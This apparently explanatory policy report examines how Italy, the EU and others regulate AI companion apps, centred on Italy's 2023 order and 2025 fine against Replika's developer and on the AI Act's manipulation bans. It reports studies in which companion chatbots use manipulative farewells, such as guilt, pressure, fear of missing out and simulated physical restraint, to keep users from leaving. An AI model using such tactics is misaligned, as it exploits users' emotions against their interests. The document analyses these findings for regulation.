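# How countries and US states regulate AI companions, and what happens across borders

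## What AI companions are and what governments try to control

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant. Two of the best-known services are Replika, which gives each user one customisable character, and Character.AI, where people chat with characters that other users have made. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. Several families have alleged that chatbots contributed to a child's suicide, and governments in Europe, Asia, Australia and North America have begun to restrict the services. Most of the rules aim to protect minors (people under 18, unless a law sets another age). Many also target emotional manipulation, meaning design or output that uses a person's feelings to steer their choices or prolong use, often against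 their interests.

The rules differ sharply from place to place, but people can easily install apps from other countries. A teenager in Dublin can install an app whose terms specify Singapore law as quickly as an Irish app. A strict rule may therefore protect the people who live under it, or it may just push them towards services that the regulator can't reach.

### What keeps the relationship going

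A language model, the software that writes a chatbot's replies, retains nothing between conversations on its own. The provider's software therefore stores facts about the user and pieces of earlier chats, then adds the relevant ones to the text that the model processes next time. The provider or the user also writes a persona, a named character with a fixed personality, usually as standing instructions to the model. The user can then return to the same character, who might ask about an exam the user mentioned earlier. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Users described comfort, recognition and a place to practise human relationships, but also attachment that disrupted their schoolwork and social lives.

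Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and all three tend to grow with the time a user spends. The apps often sell the relationship itself. In Paradot, Rauh's team saw a notice that the character was forming memories, but when the team clicked to read them, the app first showed a pitch for a paid upgrade. Linky, Paradot and Replika score the relationship in levels, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Replika puts the character's avatar in the background of the subscription screen.

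Friendships between people can lapse when someone moves away or changes jobs. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companions have no such natural endpoint, and names commercial incentives and optimisation for engagement among the likely causes of harmful traits. The paper is conceptual and offers these causal links as hypotheses for others to test, but users' accounts fit them. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported companions that ended every turn with another question. When one participant left for school, his companion told him to enjoy the day and report back that night.

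### Why a legal definition is hard to write

A legislator can define companions by what the provider built, by what people do with the product, or by what the system is capable of. Rauh and colleagues define them by what the provider built, and study only apps that market themselves as companions. A law that used this definition would not cover ChatGPT. Knox and colleagues define them by use, so that a companion is any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. That is probably the more accurate description, but as law it would cover nearly every chatbot, and a provider's duties would depend on what each user typed. Under a capability test, a companion could be any system that can sustain a relationship over many sessions. That would include a general-purpose chatbot, an assistant built for many tasks, once it has a memory and a friendly tone.

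This matters because minors mostly use general-purpose chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, in which 40% named ChatGPT as the AI they use most. One respondent wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." Of the children who use AI, 37% (about a third of all those surveyed) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and 13% did so at least weekly.

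Estimates of "companion" use vary widely with the question asked. Politicians most often quote the finding in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* that 72% of American teenagers have tried one. But that survey's definition included tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explained. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) asked American 13- to 17-year-olds about specific uses in autumn 2025. Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. In the EU, Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026) found that only 5% of teenagers said they use AI for companionship, while their parents guessed 20%.

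The newest American figures, from October 2026, again combine chatbots and companions. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds have used either, and 47% of teenagers use AI at least weekly. A larger survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found a higher rate of personal use. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the students turn to chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or help in distress. Students who used AI when distressed also reported worse mental health, but the JED researchers could not tell which led to the other.

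The best recent figure on the use of companion apps specifically comes from a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French minors aged 11 to 17, reported in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026). In the survey, 16% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they regularly use AI companions, though this age group is a small part of the sample, so the true share could be quite different. Among teenagers who use companions, 59% spend more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose tools. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction, but the gap is some evidence that companion apps differ from assistants in more than marketing.

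### Evidence of manipulative design

People often say goodbye to a companion before they close the app, which gives the provider's software a precise signal that the user is about to go. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what comes next. They audited six popular apps. For each test conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote four messages in the role of a user, the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and they recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies per app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The percentages give each tactic's share of the manipulative replies, and they add up to slightly more than 100:

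- premature exit, which suggests that the user is leaving too soon (34%)
- emotional neglect, which implies that leaving hurts the companion (21%)
- pressure to respond, usually through a direct question (20%)
- fear of missing out, a hint at something the user will get by staying (16%)
- physical or coercive restraint, such as a character who grabs the user's arm (13%)
- ignoring the goodbye altogether (3%)

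Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The 37.4% figure often cited in policy debates is the average for these five apps. It excludes the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, which produced no manipulative replies. One app is weak evidence about business models, but it shows that the behaviour is avoidable.

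The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion, sent a farewell, and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics. After a neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. When the companion replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 and stayed 98 seconds. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" more engagement is so large because the baseline was close to zero, and the best tactic added less than a minute and a half. More troublingly, curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the extra messages. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

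In a further experiment, people who read a coercive or needy farewell said they would be more likely to quit the app and to warn others. People who read the "one more thing" message, the most effective hook, reacted no worse than those who read a neutral one. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to drop coercive and needy farewells but keep the "one more thing" message, so the market alone may not correct the problem.

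The paper's abstract describes 1,200 farewells as "real", although only the apps were real. The experiments used adults in single sessions, so they don't show how the tactics affect adolescents, what repeated exposure does, or whether anyone comes to psychological harm. De Freitas and colleagues also don't know whether the replies come from developers' instructions, optimisation or an accident of training, which would make it hard to apply a law that requires proof of intent. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 participants were assigned either to chat daily with a companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The trial doesn't settle much about heavy users, because its participants were assigned a companion rather than seeking one out, but it does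 count against calling the products inherently addictive.

Rauh and colleagues studied the design of whole apps, not only the conversations. In November 2025 they tested the five most popular apps that met their criteria (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi), following a script on factory-reset phones from sign-up through free use to paid use and cancellation. Two researchers annotated each app for dark patterns, meaning interface designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense. They recorded 276, including large "subscribe" buttons beside tiny crosses, prices that appear only after the user has started on a feature, and daily rewards placed on the subscription page. When the researchers told Nomi they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, its reply included "Wait, please don't go!" Every app's terms contained clauses implying that users alone are responsible for what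 the service does, including for their own safety. Some of the annotations are subjective, as the team's disagreements over ordinary advertising suggest, and a short test can't capture what months of use are like.

### The regulator's tools, from mild to severe

The mildest tool is disclosure, which requires the provider to tell users that they are talking to a machine. This is easy for providers to implement, but the evidence suggests it has little effect on attachment. Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent users from feeling guilt, grief or a sense of obligation.

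A crisis protocol is a provider's procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Providers seem to have room for improvement. Common Sense Media found that 39% of children who had discussed their feelings with an AI had received information from a chatbot about where to get mental health support. Among the lonelier children in this group, the figure was 48%, though many of the rest presumably didn't need the information. Break reminders, which are notices that appear after a set period of use, require slightly more of the provider. They suit people who have lost track of time, but are a poor match for the participants in De Freitas's experiment who were already trying to leave.

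Age assurance is more burdensome because it affects every user. It includes any method of establishing a user's age, such as estimating it from their face or behaviour, or checking an identity document. Its usual purpose is to put younger users into a minor mode, a restricted version of the service. Most popular chatbots already set a minimum age of 13, but the share of 9-year-olds who use them suggests that age limits have little effect without checks.

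A regulator can go further and ban particular features, such as sexual roleplay or pleas not to leave, for everyone or only for minors. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would require memory of earlier conversations, which is central to the relationship, to be off by default. Bans on inducing emotional dependence, meaning reliance strong enough to harm the user's wellbeing or human relationships, are broader. They make the provider responsible for an outcome rather than for avoiding a list of features, so they cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet. But a breach is much harder to prove, because lonely people seek out companions and also do worse than others for reasons unrelated to the companion.

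The most severe tool is withdrawing the service, either by order or because the provider can't comply with the rule. This ends exposure immediately, but it can hurt the users the regulator worries about most. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reported something like grief. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five online communities of companion users, found that people's distress depended on whom they held responsible for the loss and whether they thought it was reversible. At the time of the study, no major platform had deliberately designed how a user's relationship with a companion would end.

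### Reaching a provider abroad

A law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to a provider based elsewhere because that provider serves people in the territory. A legislature can easily write this into a law by covering any service offered to people in the territory, wherever the company has its office. The provider's terms may choose the law or the arbitrators of another place. Rauh and colleagues found such clauses naming California (Replika and Paradot), Singapore (Linky) and Maryland (Nomi), and consider them incompatible with EU consumer rights. In any case, a contract between a company and its customer doesn't bind a public regulator.

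Enforcement is the difficult part. A fine works on a company that has an office, assets or valuable customers in the country. Courts generally won't collect another state's public penalties, so a small developer with no local presence can often ignore a fine. The regulator then has to work through intermediaries the developer depends on.

App stores are the obvious place to restrict a companion app. Apple and Google can remove an app from one country's store and leave it up elsewhere, and Rauh and colleagues want stores to take some responsibility for the safety of what they carry. Removal doesn't stop people from using a service in a web browser. Payment companies can refuse to process subscriptions, which has the most effect on services that rely on them for most of their income. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai also carried advertising when De Freitas and colleagues audited them, so they would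 keep some revenue. Network blocking, where internet access providers stop connecting their customers to a given site, is imprecise against general-purpose chatbots because it blocks uses such as homework help along with companionship.

### How providers and users can respond

A provider that takes a new rule seriously can comply locally, with a separate version for the territory. It can change the product everywhere, perhaps because one version is cheaper to maintain than several. The result is spillover: users elsewhere receive something different because of a law that isn't theirs. Or it can leave, usually by geo-blocking, which means refusing service to anyone who appears to be in that place. (Plenty of small providers will do none of these and wait to see if anybody notices.)

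Users have more options, and the rule's grip on them varies a good deal.

| The user's response | Where the use ends up | What the rule still controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays | The restricted service | Whatever it covers |
| Stops | Nowhere | Nothing remains to control |
| Uses a VPN | The same service, often in its foreign version | Little, unless the provider checks more than the apparent location |
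| Moves to a less regulated app | A provider outside the rule, or one that ignores it | Only what stores, payment companies and blocking can reach |
| Moves to a general-purpose chatbot | An assistant such as ChatGPT or Doubao | Depends on the legal definition |
| Runs a model at home | The user's own computer | Almost nothing |

A VPN, or virtual private network, routes a person's internet traffic through another place so that they appear to be there. Running a model at home means downloading one that its developer has released for free use. No company then checks the user's age or notices a suicidal message.

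Displacement is the movement of users from a restricted service to one that the rule does not cover or control. Switching to an unregulated app or a model run at home counts, as does switching to a general-purpose chatbot if the law leaves it out. VPN use is harder to classify, since the person may still be using the same service. It also makes displacement harder to measure, because someone who turns on a VPN disappears from the provider's usage figures for the country, just as someone who quits does.

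## Italy's order and fine against Replika

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot can't answer users without processing what they type, so Luka could comply only by blocking users in Italy. The order began the first major enforcement case against an AI companion. The EU had no rules written for companions and its AI Act was still a draft, so the Garante used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data.

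### The emergency order

The case began with press reports of tests in which Replika gave sexual or otherwise unsuitable replies to supposed minors. The Garante then examined the app and reported in its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) that the sign-up process asked only for a name, an email address and a gender, and that nothing happened when users said they were underage. The app stores listed Replika as suitable for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service banned children under 13 and let older minors in with a parent's permission.

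The GDPR requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as the person's consent or the need to perform a contract. The Garante reasoned that Luka couldn't rely on a contract with minors, because Italian law doesn't let them enter into this kind of contract, and that its privacy policy was too vague to establish another basis. The Garante came closest to addressing users' relationships with the chatbot when it said that an app which promises to lift people's mood and calm their anxiety could increase the risks to vulnerable users.

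Luka had no means of telling minors from adults, so the order covered everyone in Italy. It took effect as soon as Luka received it. The Garante's president signed it alone, using a power for cases too urgent to wait for the full board, and gave Luka 20 days to report what it had done to comply. Disobeying the order would have exposed the company to criminal penalties as well as a fine.

### How long Replika was unavailable

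Luka obeyed. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), its final decision, summarises the company's letters. On 3 March 2023 Luka wrote that it had promptly blocked access from Italy, both in the app and on its website. It asked the Garante to lift the order later that month and again in April. On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend it, on condition that Luka:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they register
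- put an age gate, a screen that asks for a date of birth, on every registration page
- add a cooling-off period, so that a minor who is turned away can't immediately enter another date
- give users in Italy an easy way to see, correct or delete their data, or to object to its use
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with software that looks for signs of age in conversations
- submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies

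These demands are modest, because an age gate relies on users to be honest about their age, and the Garante asked only for a plan for stronger checks.

On 14 July Luka replied that it had met all six conditions, but said the measures would apply in Italy once the service resumed. Replika was therefore unavailable there for at least four months, and for more than five if Luka acted as quickly as it claimed. The decision gives no reopening date. Replika was probably back by April 2025, since by then the Garante's technicians had created accounts and the Garante was ordering Luka to fix the sign-up process. The Garante didn't say where the technicians connected from.

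Nobody seems to have published data on what Italian users did in the meantime. Luka told the Garante that Italians were a minimal proportion of its users, which may explain the lack of data. So the first national ban on an AI companion offers no evidence on whether such bans protect users or just drive them elsewhere.

### The 2025 decision and the fine

The Garante opened formal proceedings in February 2024. Luka neither replied to the charges nor asked for a hearing. The Garante adopted its decision on 10 April 2025 and announced a fine of €5 million in its press release *AI* on 19 May. Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) put the fine at about $5.6 million. Replika's revenue was around $2 million a month in early 2023, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, so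 the fine equalled nearly three months of revenue at that rate. The Garante has redacted the part of its published decision about the fine while an appeal is pending.

The decision judged Luka's conduct as it stood on 2 February 2023, then checked what the company had since put right.

| GDPR articles | Breach in February 2023 | Position in April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5(1)(a) and 6, on lawful processing | The privacy policy named legal bases only in general terms, and none for developing the language model | Corrected in a new policy of February 2024 |
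| 5(1)(a), 12 and 13, on informing users | The policy was in English only, didn't make clear that the service was for adults, and gave no storage periods | Adults-only rule now clear, but still English only and without precise storage periods |
| 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1), on limiting data and building in protection | No age checks at registration or during use | Checks in place, but easy to get round |

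Luka said that its mobile app already had an age gate before the order and that adult content was behind a paywall. But the Garante found that the company introduced age checks only after the regulator intervened.

The new age checks were poor. A child who had lied about their age at sign-up could later enter their real date of birth in the profile section and keep the account. Users could avoid the 24-hour cooling-off period by opening a private browser window and giving a different email address, even a fictitious one. Luka had promised software that would detect signs of a user's age in conversations, but it reacted only when users stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then it just asked them to confirm that they were adults. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults and the privacy policy.

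It dropped one charge, that Luka lacked valid consent for processing minors' data. Its reasoning was that Replika wasn't offered to minors, so Luka didn't need a legal basis for processing that wasn't supposed to happen. This is hard to square with the Garante's own order of 2023, which cited terms of service that admitted minors with a parent's permission. It also creates an odd incentive, since a provider that bans minors on paper escapes the rules on children's consent. (It still has to keep them out, as the finding on age checks shows.)

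Along with the fine, the Garante announced a second investigation, into the language model behind Replika. It asked Luka what data the company had used to develop and train the model, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised the data. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public result of this inquiry or of the appeal, and no public record that Luka has paid the fine.

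### Jurisdiction without an EU office

The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in it. If a company has an establishment in the EU, meaning an office or similar stable presence, that country's data protection authority leads on cross-border cases under the "one-stop shop" system. A company without an establishment has to deal with the authority of every member state where it operates. Replika's developer had no EU establishment, so the Garante could act alone.

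In May 2023 Luka tried to use the one-stop shop by telling the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, where employees took part in decisions about personal data and the language model. The Garante rejected the claim because Luka hadn't named the Dutch company or supplied any document about it, and Luka's terms mentioned only Delaware and San Francisco.

The Garante also had to show that Luka offered Replika to people in Italy. EU courts look for signs such as advertising aimed at a country's public, but the Garante relied on Luka's letter about blocking Italian users. The letter is weak evidence because it proves only that Italians had been able to use the app. The Garante treated the English-only privacy policy as a breach, but the policy arguably suggests that Luka was not targeting Italy. However, Luka had more or less conceded that the GDPR applied by claiming a Dutch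 establishment, which would have brought it under the regulation whether or not it targeted Italy.

A judgment in another case has made the Garante's position less secure. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, after an investigation that began when it briefly restricted ChatGPT in 2023. The civil court in Rome annulled that fine on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland, even for breaches that had already ended. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law.

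Parts of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma's reasoning help the Garante against Luka. The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the OpenAI case before Ireland took over, and Luka has never proved that it has an establishment anywhere in the EU. But the judge also cited two rulings of Italy's supreme court as tying the Garante's power to impose penalties to a company or stable organisation in Italy. Luka has neither, so it could cite that passage in its defence. The passage was a supporting remark by a single judge at first instance, and applied as a general rule it would make foreign providers without an EU office almost immune from Italian fines, which the GDPR's drafters probably did not intend.

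The judgment also shows how a company could get its case moved to another country. If Luka had set up and documented a real Dutch office before April 2025, the case would probably have moved to the Netherlands.

### If Luka does not pay

Italy can pursue any assets that Luka has in the country, but the decision doesn't identify any, and American courts are unlikely to enforce the fine. An appeal can improve the regulator's chances of being paid. In the OpenAI case, the court suspended the fine only after the company provided a guarantee for the full €15 million, payable on demand. A suspension on the same terms would require a bank or insurer to pay if Luka lost its appeal, but whether Luka obtained one is not public.

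The Garante's order to stop processing Italian data is a more effective tool than its fine. It could issue such an order again, and Luka complied with the last one despite having no office in Italy. But the strength of the threat depends on how much the Italian market is worth to Luka. If Italy brought in 2% of Replika's revenue, the fine would exceed eleven years of Italian sales at the 2023 rate, and a company thinking only about Italy would do better to leave. That calculation changes if other European authorities follow, because each could issue a similar order for its own territory.

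A more recent case suggests that the Garante still believes it can fine American companion providers. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported, partly for being late to appoint an EU representative, a local contact that the GDPR generally requires of companies with no establishment in the EU. Luka hadn't appointed one either, saying its Dutch office made one unnecessary.

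### The removal of erotic roleplay

Soon after the order, Replika's paying users around the world lost erotic roleplay, a subscription feature that let them flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions. Companions that had reciprocated now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper, treats the removal as Luka's response to Italy. If that is right, Italy's action clearly spilled over to users in other countries.

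Luka's letters give some support to this reading. In the part of its 31 March 2023 letter about the Garante's order, Luka reported that it had limited sexual conversations to people who were already users on 1 February, the day before the order. (It had presumably restored the feature for those users by then.) In May it described the restriction on new users as one of its methods for controlling inappropriate content. However, the letters are weak evidence of motive, because a company that wants a regulator to lift an order has good reason to present recent changes as concessions.

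Some evidence also suggests another cause. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* reported that users had begun complaining in late 2022 that even the free version made unwanted sexual comments, so Luka had a problem with its product before the Garante intervened. The order also required no change outside Italy, and in Italy Replika was no longer available. None of the six conditions of June 2023 banned sexual content for adults. That month Luka offered to bar sexual conversations only for users in Italy, with a paid version there that would be romantic but not sexual, so it evidently thought separate national versions were feasible.

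The order most likely hastened a change that Luka already had reasons to make. That would still count as spillover, but voluntary spillover. A provider that had received fewer complaints about its product might have blocked users in Italy and changed nothing elsewhere.

The Harvard researchers used the removal as a natural experiment to study whether users would feel that their companion had become someone else, which the researchers call identity discontinuity, and whether this would affect users' mental health. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, so the removal could affect many of them. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the study's main figure, which is that posts related to mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% of the total before the update to 0.65% after it.

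That is a statistically significant fivefold increase, but only from about one post in 770 to one in 150. Upset people are also more likely to post, so we can't use the figures to estimate what share of Replika's users suffered. Still, the timing strongly suggests that the change played a part. The study doesn't separate out Italians, who had lost the whole service and might have reacted more strongly.

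### Data protection law and relationships

The case shows how quickly data protection law can work. Few other laws would have let an Italian authority block an American app with one official's signature. The Garante had to show that Luka couldn't identify minors and hadn't explained how it used data, and it could establish both by signing up for Replika and reading the privacy policy. It didn't have to prove that the app had harmed anyone or that Luka intended to manipulate its users.

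The final decision came 26 months after the order, when children could still get past the age checks. Such decisions are rare. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes a near-total absence of formal enforcement over the use of public data to train language models, with Italy's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as the notable exception.

The bigger weakness is that the breaches had little to do with companionship. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites Laestadius and colleagues' analysis of 582 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021, which found patterns of emotional dependence like those in dysfunctional human relationships. The Garante's decision doesn't address this dependence. Luka could comply in full by translating its privacy policy, stating how long it keeps data and fixing its age checks, even if Replika still pleaded with adults not to leave.

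The order also made no provision for adults who were already attached to their companions. Judging by the Harvard findings, some of them were probably distressed by it. A notice period would have eased that distress but left children exposed for longer.

Article 9 of the GDPR comes closer to addressing the relationship between users and their companions. It restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including data about a person's health or sex life, which people often share with companions. Luka argued that users who volunteer such information have given explicit consent. That is doubtful, because someone confiding in a character isn't obviously agreeing to anything. The Garante listed Article 9 among the suspected breaches in 2023 but left it out of the formal charges a year later, so Luka's argument remains untested.

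## EU law on AI companions, in force and proposed

No EU law in force was written for AI companions. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, name three general laws that may cover them: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the GDPR, which Italy used against Replika. The AI Act comes closest to governing the relationship between a user and a chatbot, because it bans some kinds of manipulation outright. The European Commission has proposed two more laws. Neither will be binding until the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a text.

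| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main relevance to companions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Binding since 2 February 2025 | Bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI |
| DSA, Article 28 | Binding since February 2024 | Online platforms must protect minors |
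| Parliament's resolution | Adopted 26 November 2025, not binding | Calls for a minimum age of 16 |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Would restrict simulated relationships with minors |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed 11 November 2026 | Would strengthen consumer law against manipulative design |

### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system only if it meets four conditions:

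- it uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
- the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- this causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to

Article 5(1)(b) applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". It doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to decide, but the system must still materially distort the person's behaviour, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely.

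Both bans cover providers anywhere in the world that put a system on the EU market. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. At Replika's early 2023 rate of revenue, 7% of a year's turnover would be roughly $1.7 million. Replika's maker, Luka, would probably count as a small or medium-sized company at that size, so its maximum fine for a banned practice would be less than a third of what Italy fined it over privacy policies and age checks.

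The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, changes little for AI companions. Member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise text on 13 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026). The Omnibus mainly postpones the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, and leaves the two bans unchanged. It adds a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which could affect companions that produce pictures.

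### Applying the ban to a companion that pleads

Suppose an adult types goodnight, and the companion replies that it will be miserable alone and begs them to stay. Is that illegal manipulation?

The first condition concerns the technique. The plea isn't subliminal, because the user can read it. It may be deceptive if the provider has no reason to think the character will be miserable, but the user knows that the character is software and may not be fooled. "Manipulative" fits better, but the technique must be purposeful, and De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether the farewells they recorded were deliberate. A recital in the AI Act (an explanatory paragraph in its preamble) makes clear that the provider need not have intended harm, but doesn't quite settle whether the provider must have intended the technique. An authority would want to find an instruction telling the character to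 resist goodbyes, or an internal test showing that the company kept the pleas because they worked.

Distortion is easier to show but still open to dispute. De Freitas's main experiment showed that a companion's farewell can keep people chatting, but many of those who continued said again that they wanted to leave. A regulator could argue that the companion had obstructed a clear choice. The provider could answer that these people knew what they wanted, so their ability to decide was not impaired. The provider's reading is probably closer to the wording of the ban.

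The third condition requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. Nobody can show this for a single user who stayed a little longer, because that user might have stayed anyway. A comparison with a control group can show the effect on average, and an authority could probably rely on such a comparison because the ban covers groups as well as individuals.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to prove. The extra minute or so of chat in the experiment clearly wouldn't qualify. The recital counts damage to psychological health and harm that builds up over time, so an authority could base its case on months of pleas from a companion. But it would have to show that the pleas made the user worse off, and the user may have been lonely already. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that the Act clearly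 recognise psychological damage from dependence and emotional manipulation, without requiring physical harm. The recital already partly does this, but recitals only guide how a law is interpreted. Even with clearer wording, an authority would still have to prove that the companion caused the harm.

Article 5(1)(b) makes the case easier if the user is 13, because age is one of the listed vulnerabilities and the authority needn't prove a purposeful technique. Loneliness isn't listed, and the Act's examples of a specific social or economic situation are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. A lonely adult is therefore probably not covered unless they also have a disability, which can include a lasting mental impairment. Even for the 13-year-old, the authority has to prove distortion and likely significant harm. The bans are thus much more likely to apply to a companion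 that tells a child to hide suicidal thoughts from their parents than to one that begs an adult for five more minutes.

### The disclosure duty

Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. People must be told no later than their first interaction with the system. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The Omnibus gives providers of existing systems more time to meet a separate Article 50 duty to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but it doesn't postpone the duty to tell users.

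An app that advertises an "AI friend" hardly needs a notice to comply with the disclosure duty. A persona that claims to be human in the third week of a conversation is a harder case. The provider may have met the duty on the first day, so an authority might have to treat the later claim as a deceptive technique under Article 5 and prove everything that article requires.

### What the DSA covers

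Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It exempts micro and small companies. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this duty mention the growing integration of chatbots and companions into platforms as a possible new risk to minors.

However, many companions may not be online platforms. Under the DSA, a platform stores information that its users provide and makes it available to the public. Character.AI plausibly does this because its users publish their characters, but Replika probably doesn't because its chats are private.

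The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first time it has applied the label to a chatbot. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported at the end of August that OpenAI had four months to comply. OpenAI must then assess and reduce systemic risks to minors. It isn't clear how well duties designed for search engines will work for teenagers who regularly confide in ChatGPT.

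*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), a policy brief from the think tank interface, argues that Europe's main problem in protecting minors online is a failure to enforce existing laws. This is persuasive for social media but less so for companions. The brief describes DSA cases on child protection against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and four pornography sites. A similar case against Replika's developer might fail at the first step because the app may not qualify as a platform.

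### Parliament's call for an age limit

In October 2025 the European Parliament's consumer protection committee voted for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, unless parents gave permission (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services*). The committee also wanted an absolute minimum age of 13 for social media but proposed none for companions, so a parent could have let a 10-year-old use one. MLex's *EU Parliament wants EU-wide age limit of 16 for social media* (2025) reported support from the centre-right, the Socialists, the liberals and the Greens.

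The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 26 November 2025 by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions. Parliament's official summary also lists companionship chatbots among the generative AI tools that need urgent action. The resolution created no duties, because only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind.

In its formal response, the European Commission (2026) pointed to its DSA guidelines, which include safeguards for certain AI features, and to an evaluation of them planned for 2026. The guidelines are for online platforms, so they don't cover AI companions that aren't platforms.

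### What the KIDS Act would require

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The name stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", according to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. The proposal covers social media, video-sharing platforms, games, app stores and two kinds of chatbot, which it calls "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots".

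Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, finds the boundary between the two definitions hard to predict but of little legal importance, because Article 14 imposes the same duties under both. The shared duties would also prevent one form of displacement, since a teenager who left a companion app for ChatGPT would face the same restrictions there.

Under Article 14, a provider whose chatbot is accessible to minors would have to:

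- avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- refrain by default from using a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it
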